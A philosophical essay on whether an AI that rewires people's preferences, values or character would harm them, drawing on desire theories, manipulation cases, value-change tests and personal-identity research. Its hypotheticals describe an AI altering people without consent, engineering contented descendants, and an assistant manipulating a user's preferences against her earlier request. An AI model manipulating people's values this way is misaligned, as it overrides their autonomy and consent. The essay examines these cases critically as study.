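Parfit gives an example of a directly installed preference, in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful. The rest of your life goes on as before.

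Parfit imagines addicting you to a drug so that you wake each morning with a strong desire for an injection, which he always supplies. A theory that adds up every desire, which Parfit calls summative, implies that he would be doing you a favour. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your regret at being an addict subtracts 1 a day, you gain 9 a day, or 3,285 a year. Parfit finds this implausible. An AI that maximised satisfied desires could do the same with any craving that was easy to satisfy.

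His remedy is to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Local preferences, such as this morning's desire for an injection, are left out because you already considered them when deciding what sort of life you want. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to stop being one, so the drug does you no good.

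Parfit's remedy gives the right answer about the drug only because the addict still regrets the addiction. The doctor, however, wants a whole life of arranging tiles, not just the next tile, and she is glad when she looks back on how her life has gone. An AI that can install a local preference can also install a global one, so the remedy protects people only from an AI that changes their local preferences and leaves their global ones alone.

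Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the example works even against summative theories. It is hard to imagine strongly wanting something, knowing that you are getting it, still wanting it, and feeling no pleasure. If the injection is pleasant, the addict is like someone who craves coffee every morning and always has some in the cupboard, which does not seem bad.

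Heathwood's own example is closer to the doctor's position. A billionaire offers you a Brand-New Life in a city that does not appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that bores you. You can never go back, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left. Your present life is decent, with some disappointments, but the new one will satisfy far more of the desires you will have while living it.

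Most people would refuse the Brand-New Life without a second thought. A desire theorist can defend the refusal by judging both lives by the desires you have now, but this has the odd result that the new life would be worse for you if you refuse it and better for you if you accept it. The rule also implies that you should never try an unfamiliar dish you have no desire for, even if you would love it. So Heathwood, like Parfit, judges each life by the desires the person would have while living it, and concludes that the Brand-New Life would be better for you. He says he would still refuse it and doesn't think refusing is irrational, but he leaves open what makes it rational.

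*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a similar pill, which would leave a man better off by every subjective measure. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, he would have true beliefs about his relationships and his effect on the world. Because he isn't deceived, an objection to the pill has to concern the loss of his old attachments.

If Heathwood is right, we can say that the tile life is better for the doctor and that she was still entitled to refuse it. Unlike the billionaire, who makes an offer, the AI operates without consent and takes away a choice that even a convinced desire theorist would want to keep.

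Parfit points out that being glad of a life does not show it is the better one. If he stays at home to read *King Lear*, he may be glad he did, but if he had gone to a party, he might have been glad of that instead. If being glad of an evening showed that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. That works when the strength of his gladness depends on what the evening was like, but not when an AI sets the strength directly, since it could make the doctor delighted with anything.

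Someone who finds these conclusions unacceptable can limit which desires count. Parfit discusses a man, imagined by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass although he could make great progress in mathematics. On a pure desire theory, counting grass could be the best life for him. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, avoided such results by defining a man's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This would rule out the tiles, if it is more rational to want to cure diseases than to arrange tiles. But it requires a judgement about what is worth wanting, which desire theories were meant to avoid.

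### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring which desires they have. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may have a second-order desire not to want one. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict takes a drug while wishing that some other desire moved him. According to course notes from Pomona College, the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and does not care which of his desires moves him.

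If an AI gave the doctor a craving for tiles and changed nothing else, she would be an unwilling addict. She would reach for the tiles and hate doing it, much as some patients on dopamine drugs are horrified by their gambling. But second-order desires are also brain states, so the AI could make her want to want the tiles. By Frankfurt's standard, her will would then be as free as anyone's.

Alfred Mele invented Ann and Beth to raise this problem for theories like Frankfurt's. Ann is devoted to her work and Beth is not, so manipulators study Ann's values, install them in Beth and erase whatever competes with them. Beth now endorses her way of life on reflection, just as Ann does. In the version in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth then decides to skip a camping trip, and most readers feel that she is not responsible for the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia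 of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* counts Frankfurt's theory among several that face an "especially troubling" problem with cases like this.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence and later wrote that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is morally responsible for what they do with it, provided that their desires fit together well enough to be their own. He thought we all owe our characters to things we did not control. He may be right about responsibility. If the altered doctor steals another woman's tiles, it seems fair to blame her. But we can blame her without thinking that the operation was good for her or that the AI had any right to perform it.

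Higher-order desires can also be the least free part of a person. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes but whose upbringing has taught her to want only obedient desires. Frankfurt's hierarchy suggests that she would be freer if she overcame her reluctance, but Friedman thinks the reluctance is more her own. In the same way, if the doctor sometimes feels a pang when she passes a hospital, the pang is what remains of a judgement she made for herself, but the AI might treat it as a fault it had missed.

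Many philosophers therefore look at how a person acquired their values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes views on which values lack authority if the process that produced them bypassed the person's capacity to assess and endorse them. These views explain what is wrong in Beth's case and the doctor's, but they explain less about altered descendants. 1000-Word Philosophy points out that lack of consent cannot explain the wrong if the manipulators do their work before their victim has any character at all. Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who builds an embryo so that the person it becomes will one day do what she intends. A child whom an AI has engineered to be content is in the same position, because the AI chose the child's values before there was a person whose capacity to assess them could be bypassed.

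### Earlier and later selves

Carroll and colleagues begin their paper on changing preferences with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does, and in the end she eats what she likes and is happy with the help she got. When she first made the request, she would have been horrified by this outcome. The eight objectives they compare differ, in effect, in whether the assistant should follow Alice's earlier preferences or her later ones.

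In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from an earlier point in her life and unobjectionable from a later one. If that is right, the doctor was correct to dread the tiles and is now correct to enjoy them. But an AI about to alter someone would still need to know which of the two judgements should guide it.

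In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. He argues that the prudent choice is the life a person will favour most while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. This is sensible advice for someone who is afraid of having children but would love being a parent. It also implies that the doctor should have the operation, because she will favour the tile life more strongly than she ever favoured medicine.

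Tomašev and colleagues summarise Richard Pettigrew's 2019 theory, the Aggregate Utility Solution, as a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Under this theory, the value of a life *L* is the sum of *w* × *u*(*L*) over all the selves in it, where *u*(*L*) is how good a self thinks the life is and *w* is the weight that self receives.

We can apply this to the doctor by treating each year of her life as a separate self. She has lived 30 years and has *n* to come. If the AI leaves her alone, every self gives her life a 6. If it alters her, the 30 earlier selves give her life −5 and the later ones give it 10. With equal weights, the unaltered life scores 6 × (30 + *n*) and the altered one scores 10 × *n* − 150, so the altered life scores higher once *n* is more than 82. Over an ordinary lifespan, the total would therefore favor leaving her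 alone, but an AI that also kept her alive for centuries could reverse that result by creating enough contented later selves. Bob's case works in the same way.

We need not weigh all selves equally. If selves who owe their values to the operation count for 0.6, the altered life is worth 6 × *n* − 150 and never matches the unaltered one. But choosing that weight assumes that imposed values carry less authority, which is what we hoped to learn from the calculation. If the AI can also set how highly the altered doctor rates her life, it can overcome any fixed weight above zero by making that rating high enough.

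Giving no weight to the preferences people have after a change would be too strict. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform what people know and who they are. People held to the values they had at twenty would miss such experiences and could not outgrow a prejudice.

### Hens that do not mind the cage

Altering people to enjoy confinement is hypothetical, but philosophers have argued in detail about doing something similar to farm animals. Hens in crowded sheds peck at one another and pull out feathers. Some chickens carry a mutation that makes them blind from birth and seem to mind crowding less than sighted hens do. In 2008 Paul Thompson, a philosopher of agriculture, asked whether farmers should switch to blind hens if those hens suffer less, which he called the blind chicken problem.

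Thompson called this kind of change, in which breeders or engineers reduce an animal's abilities to spare it suffering, disenhancement. He found it odd that several mainstream theories about what people owe to animals support disenhancement when most people feel sure it is wrong. In his view, attempts to build a theory on that feeling had not succeeded.

Adam Shriver argued in 2009 that everyone who cares about animal welfare should agree to replace present livestock with animals less able to suffer, if scientists can produce them, because factory farms were causing more suffering than when Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* came out more than thirty years earlier. Pain has a sensory side, which tells an animal where it is hurt and how badly, and an emotional side, which makes the animal mind being hurt. Experiments on mice suggested that geneticists could weaken the emotional side and leave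 most of the sensory side working, so that an animal would still pull away from something sharp. Bernard Rollin had argued earlier that each kind of animal has a nature that gives it needs. He thought it wrong to thwart those needs, but not necessarily wrong to change the nature, as long as the new animals are no worse off than their parents were.

Bernice Bovenkerk and two colleagues objected in 2002 that such changes violate an animal's integrity, its wholeness as a member of its kind. On their view, a blind hen lacks something that belongs to being a hen, even if she never misses it. Defenders of disenhancement can answer that this objection describes our discomfort, since the hen feels none. Clare Palmer argued in 2011 that a hen bred to be blind would not otherwise have existed, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that her breeder has harmed her.

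Palmer's argument about hens also bears on altered descendants, who owe their existence to the AI that designed them. It does not justify altering the doctor, who existed before the change and had something to lose. She also had opinions about what kind of person to be, and there is no sign that hens have similar opinions about themselves.

Shriver's argument also depends on farms staying as they are. He offers disenhancement as a way to reduce suffering given that most people will not stop eating cheap meat. An outsider can reasonably say this, but it sounds much worse from the farmer who built the sheds. An AI in control of the world would be in the farmer's position, because it would have chosen the conditions people lived in. It could not argue that altering people was the kindest way to fit them to those conditions.

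### Four tests of a change in values

Nora Ammann, a researcher who writes about AI and changing values, asks how a change in values came about and sets aside whether the new values are good. In her example, Daniel suspects he is missing something about jazz, so he goes to concerts for several weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but Ammann considers only Daniel's change legitimate, because he directed it himself and could have stopped or changed course at any point. She finds Finley's case harder. Finley gets hooked on jazz after a recommender system keeps supplying videos about it. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but the system serves its company's interests. Ammann concludes that self-direction matters but does not settle every case.

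According to Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes in people's values, but they must not prevent legitimate ones either. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the person agreed to the change beforehand, whether they would endorse it from a standpoint the change did not produce, whether the process was responsive to reasons, and whether they can undo it.

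| Change | Prior consent | Reflective endorsement | Answers to reasons | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Rarely, for young children | Usually, but education shaped the standpoint | Mostly | Hardly at all |
| Talking therapy | Usually | Usually | Mostly | Partly |
| Antidepressants | Usually | Often | No | Mostly, though stopping can be difficult |
| Imposed alteration | No | No, unless the earlier person would have approved | No | Only if the AI allows it |

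Ordinary schooling and antidepressants each fail at least one test, yet nearly everyone accepts them, so failing one test can't be enough to condemn a change. Each test also gives poor results in some cases.

**Prior consent.** A man in a psychotic episode believes his family is poisoning him, and psychiatrists treat him against his will. Months later he thanks them. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed that the prospect of such gratitude could help to justify compulsory treatment, an idea that became known as the "thank-you theory". The recovered man judges by values he held before he fell ill, and he might have signed a form in advance asking for treatment. The doctor whom the AI altered is grateful too, so the theory might seem to justify altering her as well, but she would have refused if asked in advance. Even when someone consents, the consent may carry little weight. Elsa may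 have joined the cult freely, but nobody who agrees to a transforming experience fully knows what they are agreeing to. Paul compares such choices to deciding whether to become a vampire.

**Reflective endorsement.** Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, is an ambitious version of this test in which an AI is guided by what people's wiser and better selves would largely agree on. If the AI extrapolates from the doctor as she was before the operation, it will probably find that she would have hated the change, but if it starts from her as she is now, it may find an even greater enthusiasm for tiles. She is not mistaken about any fact, so more knowledge would not correct this, and the person she wishes she were is a better arranger of tiles. The result therefore depends on which version of her the AI starts from, and an AI that altered people before extrapolating could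 pass the test.

Judging a change from the standpoint of the person before it does not always work either. If a woman started school at four, her education helped form any adult standpoint from which she could judge it. She can at best use some of what she learned to criticise the rest, and a good education makes this easier. But an AI could leave the doctor's critical abilities intact and still ensure that they never led the doctor to reject the tiles.

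One test is whether the process that changed someone's preferences responded to reasons. A chemist persuaded by evidence to abandon a theory would have kept it if the evidence for it had been stronger. A doctor whom an AI altered to love coloured tiles instead of medical research would have come to love them however good or bad the case for them was. Antidepressants fail this test too. A man who has lost all interest in his children may care about them again after several weeks of taking the drug, without having heard any argument, and most people think he has recovered something of his own. One explanation is that depression had stopped him responding to reasons he already had, and the drug removed that obstacle. That seems true of him, but an AI might also describe the doctor's ambition as an obstacle and claim that removing it freed her to appreciate colour. An AI could also pass the test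 while controlling the result. If it gave her only true and relevant evidence, but chose every piece to discourage her from medical research, she would be responding to reasons that the AI had selected.

**Reversibility.** People cannot unlearn how to read, and few parents could go back to not caring about their children, but we don't object to reading or parenthood for that reason. Being able to reverse a change may also offer no protection. Suppose the AI gives the doctor a switch that would restore her old values within a minute. She is free to press it but never will, because the operation removed her reason to.

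A better safeguard would be for the AI to restore her old values for a month every ten years and let her decide, in that state, whether to go back to the tiles. Her answer would then be evidence, because the AI would not have fixed it in advance. She might choose the tiles if she found the research hopeless. If she refused, the altered doctor would lose her life of tiles because of a decision she considers misguided, and she could complain that the AI was now imposing medicine on her. We can side with the restored doctor only if we hold that her values have more authority because she formed them through twenty years of her own work and choices. This safeguard would not work for altered descendants, who have no earlier values to restore.

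## Whether an altered person is the same person

A switch that restores the doctor's old values, or a month of restoration every ten years, could help her only if she remains the same person throughout. If her life ended during the operation and someone else woke up with her memories and a love of tiles, nothing that happens afterwards can benefit or compensate the doctor. Similarly, in the bliss case, a hedonist can claim that the AI has given a woman the best life anyone has ever had only if she is the one living it. Whether an altered person is the same person also bears on Greenblatt's choice to count it as death when an AI turns someone into "an extremely different person" against their will.

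### Still existing and being much changed

"The same person" has two meanings. A boy in an old photograph and the bald man holding it are numerically identical if they are one human being. People also say that someone is the same person when they mean that he has not changed much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* imagines a woman called Baffles who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Her friends may say that she has become a different person, but they presuppose that Baffles existed before the change and that she still exists, which is a separate question.

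So the doctor's husband could be right that she is not the woman he married and still be married to her. Greenblatt's phrase most naturally means that someone has changed a great deal, although he uses it to count deaths.

### Four accounts of survival

According to animalism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Eric Olson, each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism stays alive. All the altered survivors pass this test, as would a patient in an irreversible vegetative state. The usual objection concerns brain transplants. Most people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would go with it, but animalism implies that you would stay behind with an empty skull. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to accept, but they answer that if you are not the animal in your chair, two beings are sitting there thinking your thoughts, and you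 could never find out which of them you are. The objection does not arise in these cases, because the AI does not move anyone's brain.

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century prefer some version of psychological continuity. The simplest version, often attributed to John Locke, is that you are the same person as anyone whose experiences you can remember. This leads to a contradiction if a student pays a fine for overdue library books, remembers the fine as a middle-aged lawyer, and in old age remembers her law career but not the fine. The old woman would be the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the same person as the student, but the old woman would not be the same person as the student.

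Later versions replace memory with a broader set of psychological connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a future being as psychologically *connected* with you if her states of mind then exist in large part because of yours now, and as psychologically *continuous* with you if a chain of such connections links the two of you. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit requires each link to be strong. Two days in a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.

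Suppose the doctor would normally carry 10,000 memories, beliefs, skills and intentions from Monday to Tuesday, and the AI replaces the 1,000 that concern what she cares about. She keeps 9,000, so she survives. Nobody can count these connections, and Parfit did not think the threshold could be precise, but neither the doctor nor the sedated man is anywhere near it.

It is harder to say whether the woman in the bliss case survived. People keep their beliefs through a dreamless sleep, and she might likewise keep her character and the plot of her unfinished novel without thinking about them. If the AI switched off the current and she asked for her manuscript, that would show she had survived. But if years of stimulation had worn away her character and her memory of the plot, she would have ceased to exist at some point while her body was still alive.

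Continuity also depends on the speed of the change. If the AI replaced 1% of a person's mind each day, choosing the parts at random, the person would be strongly connected to who they were the day before. About half of the original mind would remain after 69 days and 1% after 460. On Parfit's definition, the person at the end would be continuous with the person at the start, whereas someone who underwent the whole change overnight would not be.

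Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), holds that we are embodied minds. A person continues to exist as long as enough of her brain survives, and works well enough, to keep producing consciousness. All three altered people are conscious, so on his view all three survive. McMahan separates survival from how much reason a person has to care about her future, which depends on how closely her present mind is connected to her future one.

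Marya Schechtman's narrative account, published in 1996, concerns what makes experiences and traits a person's own. On her view, people become persons by living their lives as continuing stories. They needn't tell the story to anyone, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must not contradict plain facts. The woman on the bliss loop has no continuing story, so a human being remains but arguably no person does. The sedated man's story continues, though he has less motivation. The doctor can give a true and orderly account of herself, in which she worked on a disease for twenty years, the AI operated on her, and now she arranges tiles. It is debatable whether that is one story with an abrupt turn or two stories, since the operation caused the change and she had no reason of her own to make it.

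In a later book, Schechtman gave more weight to how other people treat someone, as when a family still treats a grandmother who no longer knows them as one of the family. If an AI altered everybody at once, there might be nobody left to treat the altered people this way. Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, also mentions minimalist accounts, on which sentience alone is enough for a person to survive. On those accounts, all three people would survive.

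| Account | What has to continue | Bliss | Sedation | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism (Olson) | The living organism | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Psychological continuity (Parfit, Shoemaker) | A chain of strong psychological connections | Survives only if her memories and character are still stored | Survives | Survives, unless the change is both sudden and vast |
| Embodied mind (McMahan) | Enough of a working brain to produce consciousness | Survives, with little reason to look forward to it | Survives | Survives, with less reason to care about her future |
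| Narrative (Schechtman) | A life the person lives and can explain as a story | Probably does not survive as a person | Survives | Disputable |

Sydney Shoemaker, listed in the same row as Parfit, thought that a person could even move to another body if a machine copied all their mental states into it. The table doesn't include altered descendants because there was never an earlier person they could be the same as.

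### Fear that outlasts a change of character

Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) describes one experiment in two ways that seem to prove opposite things. In the first, a machine moves all of A's memories and character into B's body, and all of B's into A's. Before the swap, the experimenter says that one of the two resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks A and B to choose selfishly which body gets which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures that body instead. The person in B's body will remember making the choice and complain that he didn't get what he asked for. A seems to have moved into B's body, and to have been wise to care about where his mind was going rather than about his old body.

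In the second description, someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, and then that you will have forgotten everything else too, but neither announcement comforts you. Then he says that you will have a different character and will seem to remember someone else's life. Williams thinks you would still be terrified of the torture, and would now dread the changes to your mind as well.

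He splits the procedure into six predictions, each of which ends with the torture of A:

1. An operation wipes out A's memories.
2. It also changes A's character.
3. It also gives A false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. The operation copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. A similar operation puts A's character and memories into B.

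Everyone agrees that A should be afraid in the first case. Each later case adds something that seems irrelevant to whether A will feel the pain, and the sixth adds only something that happens to B. But the sixth case is the same as the machine case described first, in which A seemed to have escaped into B's body.

Williams wrote that he was "not in the least clear" which option it would be wise to take. He also noticed that the argument for following the mind relies on looking at A and B from outside, while the argument for staying with the body relies on what A can expect. Much of the later discussion has been about this contrast, including Ninan's *Williams on the self and the future* (2021).

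Pain suits the second argument unusually well, because how much torture hurts hardly depends on a person's beliefs or values. Other evils do depend on them, so a man who is terrified of heights has no reason to dread standing on a mountain next week if someone will cure his phobia first. The doctor's dread of tedium is similar, since the operation will stop tiles from boring her. Williams adds that people also fear the change itself. Many find the prospect of "contented madness or vegetableness" appalling, although they know that it would not be appalling for them at the time. So the doctor can consistently expect to enjoy her afternoons after the operation and be horrified by that beforehand.

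If it makes sense to fear future pain however much one's character will change, it should make sense to hope for future pleasure too. That helps defenders of engineered bliss, who need the woman on the loop to be the same woman who wanted to finish a novel. It also means that an AI that botched its work and left people craving without enjoyment could not claim that the sufferers were new people whom nobody had wronged.

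### A row of switches

Parfit thought that Williams's series was convincing only because it stopped too early. He imagined a surgeon with a long row of switches, each of which replaces a few of your memories and traits with Napoleon's. After one switch, you are obviously still there. After all of them, the resulting person has Napoleon's character and seems to remember Austerlitz. If survival requires psychological continuity, then one of the switches must kill you, even though it differs from its neighbour by as little as the memory of one breakfast. This is hard to believe, and it might tempt us to agree that you survive the whole series.

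Parfit then let the switches replace cells as well. At the far end of this second row, the surgeon has destroyed your brain and body and built a replica of Greta Garbo out of new matter. Hardly anyone could think that you survive this, but it is as hard to believe as before that one particular switch ends your existence. Parfit concluded that in the middle of the row, the question of whether the resulting person is you has no answer. He compared it to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Someone who knows these facts knows everything that happened, even without deciding whether it is *really* the same club.

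Williams had already objected to this kind of answer. Such an answer may satisfy an observer, but A has to decide whether to be afraid. He can't expect to be half in pain, or both imagine the torture from the inside and refrain from imagining it. Parfit agreed that the indeterminacy is very hard to believe about oneself. He thought this was because we falsely believe that each of us is something beyond a body, a brain and a series of experiences. Who is right depends largely on whether the vividness of A's fear is evidence about A's future or only about human psychology.

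An AI could rebuild the doctor in a thousand steps, each changing her less than a good holiday would. It could truthfully say that no single step had killed her, but that would not show that she had survived all of them.

### What would be lost by degrees

Parfit's best-known conclusion is that identity is not what matters when people hope to survive. His argument depends on an imaginary operation called fission. People can live with one cerebral hemisphere, and surgeons sometimes remove the other to treat severe epilepsy. Suppose they put each of your hemispheres into a different empty head. Both of the people who wake up are psychologically continuous with you, but you cannot be identical with both, because they are two people and you are one. A common reply is that you are neither of them, so fission kills you. Yet you would have lived if only one hemisphere had survived its transplant,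 and it would be absurd to ask the surgeons to destroy the other one to save your life. Parfit infers that you have reason to want someone in the future to be connected or continuous with you in the right way, but no reason to want to continue existing for its own sake.

Some philosophers reject the inference. David Lewis thought that two people had shared your body all along and that the operation only separates them, so identity and what matters always coincide. Others, such as Trenton Merricks, have defended the importance of identity directly.

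If Parfit is right, we can ask how much of what mattered to the doctor is gone instead of whether she is still there. She keeps her memories of medical school, her command of the literature and her jokes, but loses her intentions, including the experiment she had planned for the spring, and her ambitions for her students. The sedated man loses less. The woman on the bliss loop may still have everything stored but, in practice, be connected to none of it.

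McMahan measures a person's present interest in a future good by the size of the good, reduced according to how weakly she is tied to whoever will enjoy it. He gives no numbers, but as an illustration, if the woman's bliss would be worth 100 to her later self and the tie between them is 0.2, her interest in it now is 20. An ordinary old age worth 40, with a tie of 0.9, gives her an interest of 36. She could therefore be a convinced hedonist, believe that she would survive the operation, and still have a selfish reason to refuse it.

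Parfit also described a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, whatever he says later, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as gone too. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit says that the wife might plausibly feel bound to the young man she married, and feel that her husband can't release her. He does not say that the older man is numerically someone else. The doctor might have made her husband promise to keep her laboratory open. Most of us would hesitate to bind a man of fifty to what he wanted at twenty-five, but the nobleman grew into his new opinions, whereas an AI gave the doctor hers.

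### Moral traits and the self

Psychologists have tested which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. For *The essential moral self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols ran five online studies of Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has a car crash in 2049 and receives new brain tissue. Depending on the version, he then loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires, his conscience, or nothing. Participants rated the claim that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

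| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Recognition of objects | 2.7 |
| All memories of his past | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average rating past the neutral midpoint of 4. The Jim without desires is a more extreme case than the sedated man, who still wants his dinner and his children's company. Even so, most people who read about this Jim thought he was still Jim, if only just.

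In the second study, 209 people judged pills that would each remove one trait, on a scale from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). The average rating was 61% for removing moral traits, 52% for personality traits, 40% for desires, 39% for memories and 38% for perceptual abilities. Some individual items resemble the changes in the altered survivors. Removing anxiety scored 54% and removing industriousness 51%. Removing the wish to be a doctor scored 36%, compared with 64% for removing empathy for the suffering of others. If these answers are a guide, people would think the doctor much more changed if she had stopped caring about patients than if she had only changed her occupation, and the case does not specify which happened.

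The other three studies asked 318 people what would travel with a soul into a new body, 118 people what would survive reincarnation, and 79 people which changes in an old friend would most alter his true self. Moral traits came first each time. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication that also compared morality with ideology and religion. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a public atlas of replication attempts, lists only this replication.

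Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) found that people expected losing widely shared moral beliefs, for example about murder, to alter them more than changing their minds on controversial ones, such as abortion. The more a change would damage their relationships, the more they thought it would change who they were.

Families of people with dementia have seen such changes. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives and carers through online support groups, three-quarters of them partners of the patient. Seventy-six patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mostly attacks movement. Relatives rated on a five-point scale whether the patient was still the same person underneath, and the averages were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for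 ALS. On a combined measure of identity change, frontotemporal dementia and ALS differed by about one and a half standard deviations, although all three diseases interfered with daily life to much the same degree.

In a statistical model that separated the symptoms, moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Other symptoms being equal, patients one standard deviation higher on moral change were 0.73 of a standard deviation higher on identity change. Trouble with language had a coefficient of 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The same relatives supplied both sets of ratings, so a wife who felt that she was living with a stranger may also have judged her husband's morals more harshly.

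### Changes for the worse

People often cite Phineas Gage to show that a big enough change ends a person. Gage was a railway worker whose friends found him "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. Historians dispute how much he really changed. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether the direction of the change matters. Each of 140 people read a story in which either a kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. They then rated the outcome on a scale from 1 (one man had changed) to 7 (the original had ceased to exist).

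The average rating was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A second experiment with another 140 people used the Russian nobleman, with an average of 3.63, and a reversed version in which he starts out determined to keep the land, with an average of 2.85. All four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale, so the typical participant thought Phineas had survived but was less sure when he had turned cruel.

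Tobia reports a larger effect on a practical question in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*. In the study's scenario, a man called John has brain surgery and then wants a laboratory to destroy data it collected about him before the operation. Only John has the right to demand this. About 120 people rated whether the man was still John and the laboratory should therefore destroy the data. They were one point more doubtful on a seven-point scale if the surgery had made him cruel than if it had made him kind.

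This creates a problem for the argument that an alteration was wrong because it destroyed the person. If people judge that the person is gone partly because they think the change was bad, they cannot use that judgment to prove that the change was bad. The same problem applies in reverse to the judgments of altered survivors. Survivors rewired to approve of the AI would see the rewiring as an improvement, so they would tend to say that everyone was still the same person.

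### What the answers measure

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Starmans and Bloom argue that many of these experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. A participant who says that Jim is not the same person may mean only that he has changed a lot. English uses "the same" for both ideas, but Lithuanian has one phrase for being numerically the same and another for being alike. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika tested both phrases in 2016, participants were much more likely to say that a man who had lost his memory was the same in the numerical sense.

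De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, accept the distinction between becoming dissimilar and becoming a different person, but deny that dissimilarity can explain the results. Tobia's experiments seem to support their view, because a kind man who turns cruel differs from his old self as much as a cruel man who turns kind. Tobia had also tried to rule out the reading that the man is merely dissimilar by describing two characters who disagree about whether the original man still exists.

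That may not have been enough. In *One—But Not the Same*, John Schwenkler and colleagues revisited the Jim and Phineas experiments in two preregistered studies. They avoided the phrase "same person" and looked at which names and pronouns participants would use, such as whether participants would say that *he* used to be kind. With this method, the answers no longer showed that the kind of loss or the direction of the change made a difference.

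*Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* uses a bank example to make the same point. If the injured man tried to withdraw money, nobody would refuse him on the grounds that he wasn't Phineas. The paper suggests that people apply two standards at once, much as they might say that a bored careerist with a laboratory is a scientist in one sense but not a true scientist. The injured man is obviously Phineas by one standard but has lost what made him Phineas by the other. The doctor's husband could use both standards in one sentence without contradicting himself.

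The surveys are therefore weak evidence that altered people cease to exist, though they are better evidence about what their families would mourn. The criticism weakens the dementia study least, because feeling that you live with a stranger is a misfortune whether or not that person's identity has changed.

### Patients with stimulators

Patients treated with deep brain stimulation can report whether they still feel like themselves. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues in Paris described interviews with 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery. Nearly all could move better, but about two-thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Ethicists cited such reports in debating whether stimulation threatens patients' identity.

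Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues replied in 2018 that the debate rested on too little evidence. They traced its claims to a small number of case reports and interviews, which later papers cited repeatedly, and found few studies that had measured personality properly before and after surgery. The changes may also have other causes, since Parkinson's disease itself changes people, and doctors usually cut patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which can leave them apathetic. The philosopher Françoise Baylis had already argued that stimulation poses no special threat to identity, because people constantly revise their life stories after illness, migration or divorce. In interviews that Tobia cites, neurosurgical patients did not worry about their identity before surgery, perhaps because they expected to get better.

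The evidence is too thin to show how often, or how much, stimulation with electrodes changes character, or to rule out such changes. A patient who says "I don't recognise myself" assumes that there is one self before and after, so even the most troubling reports describe people who feel much changed.

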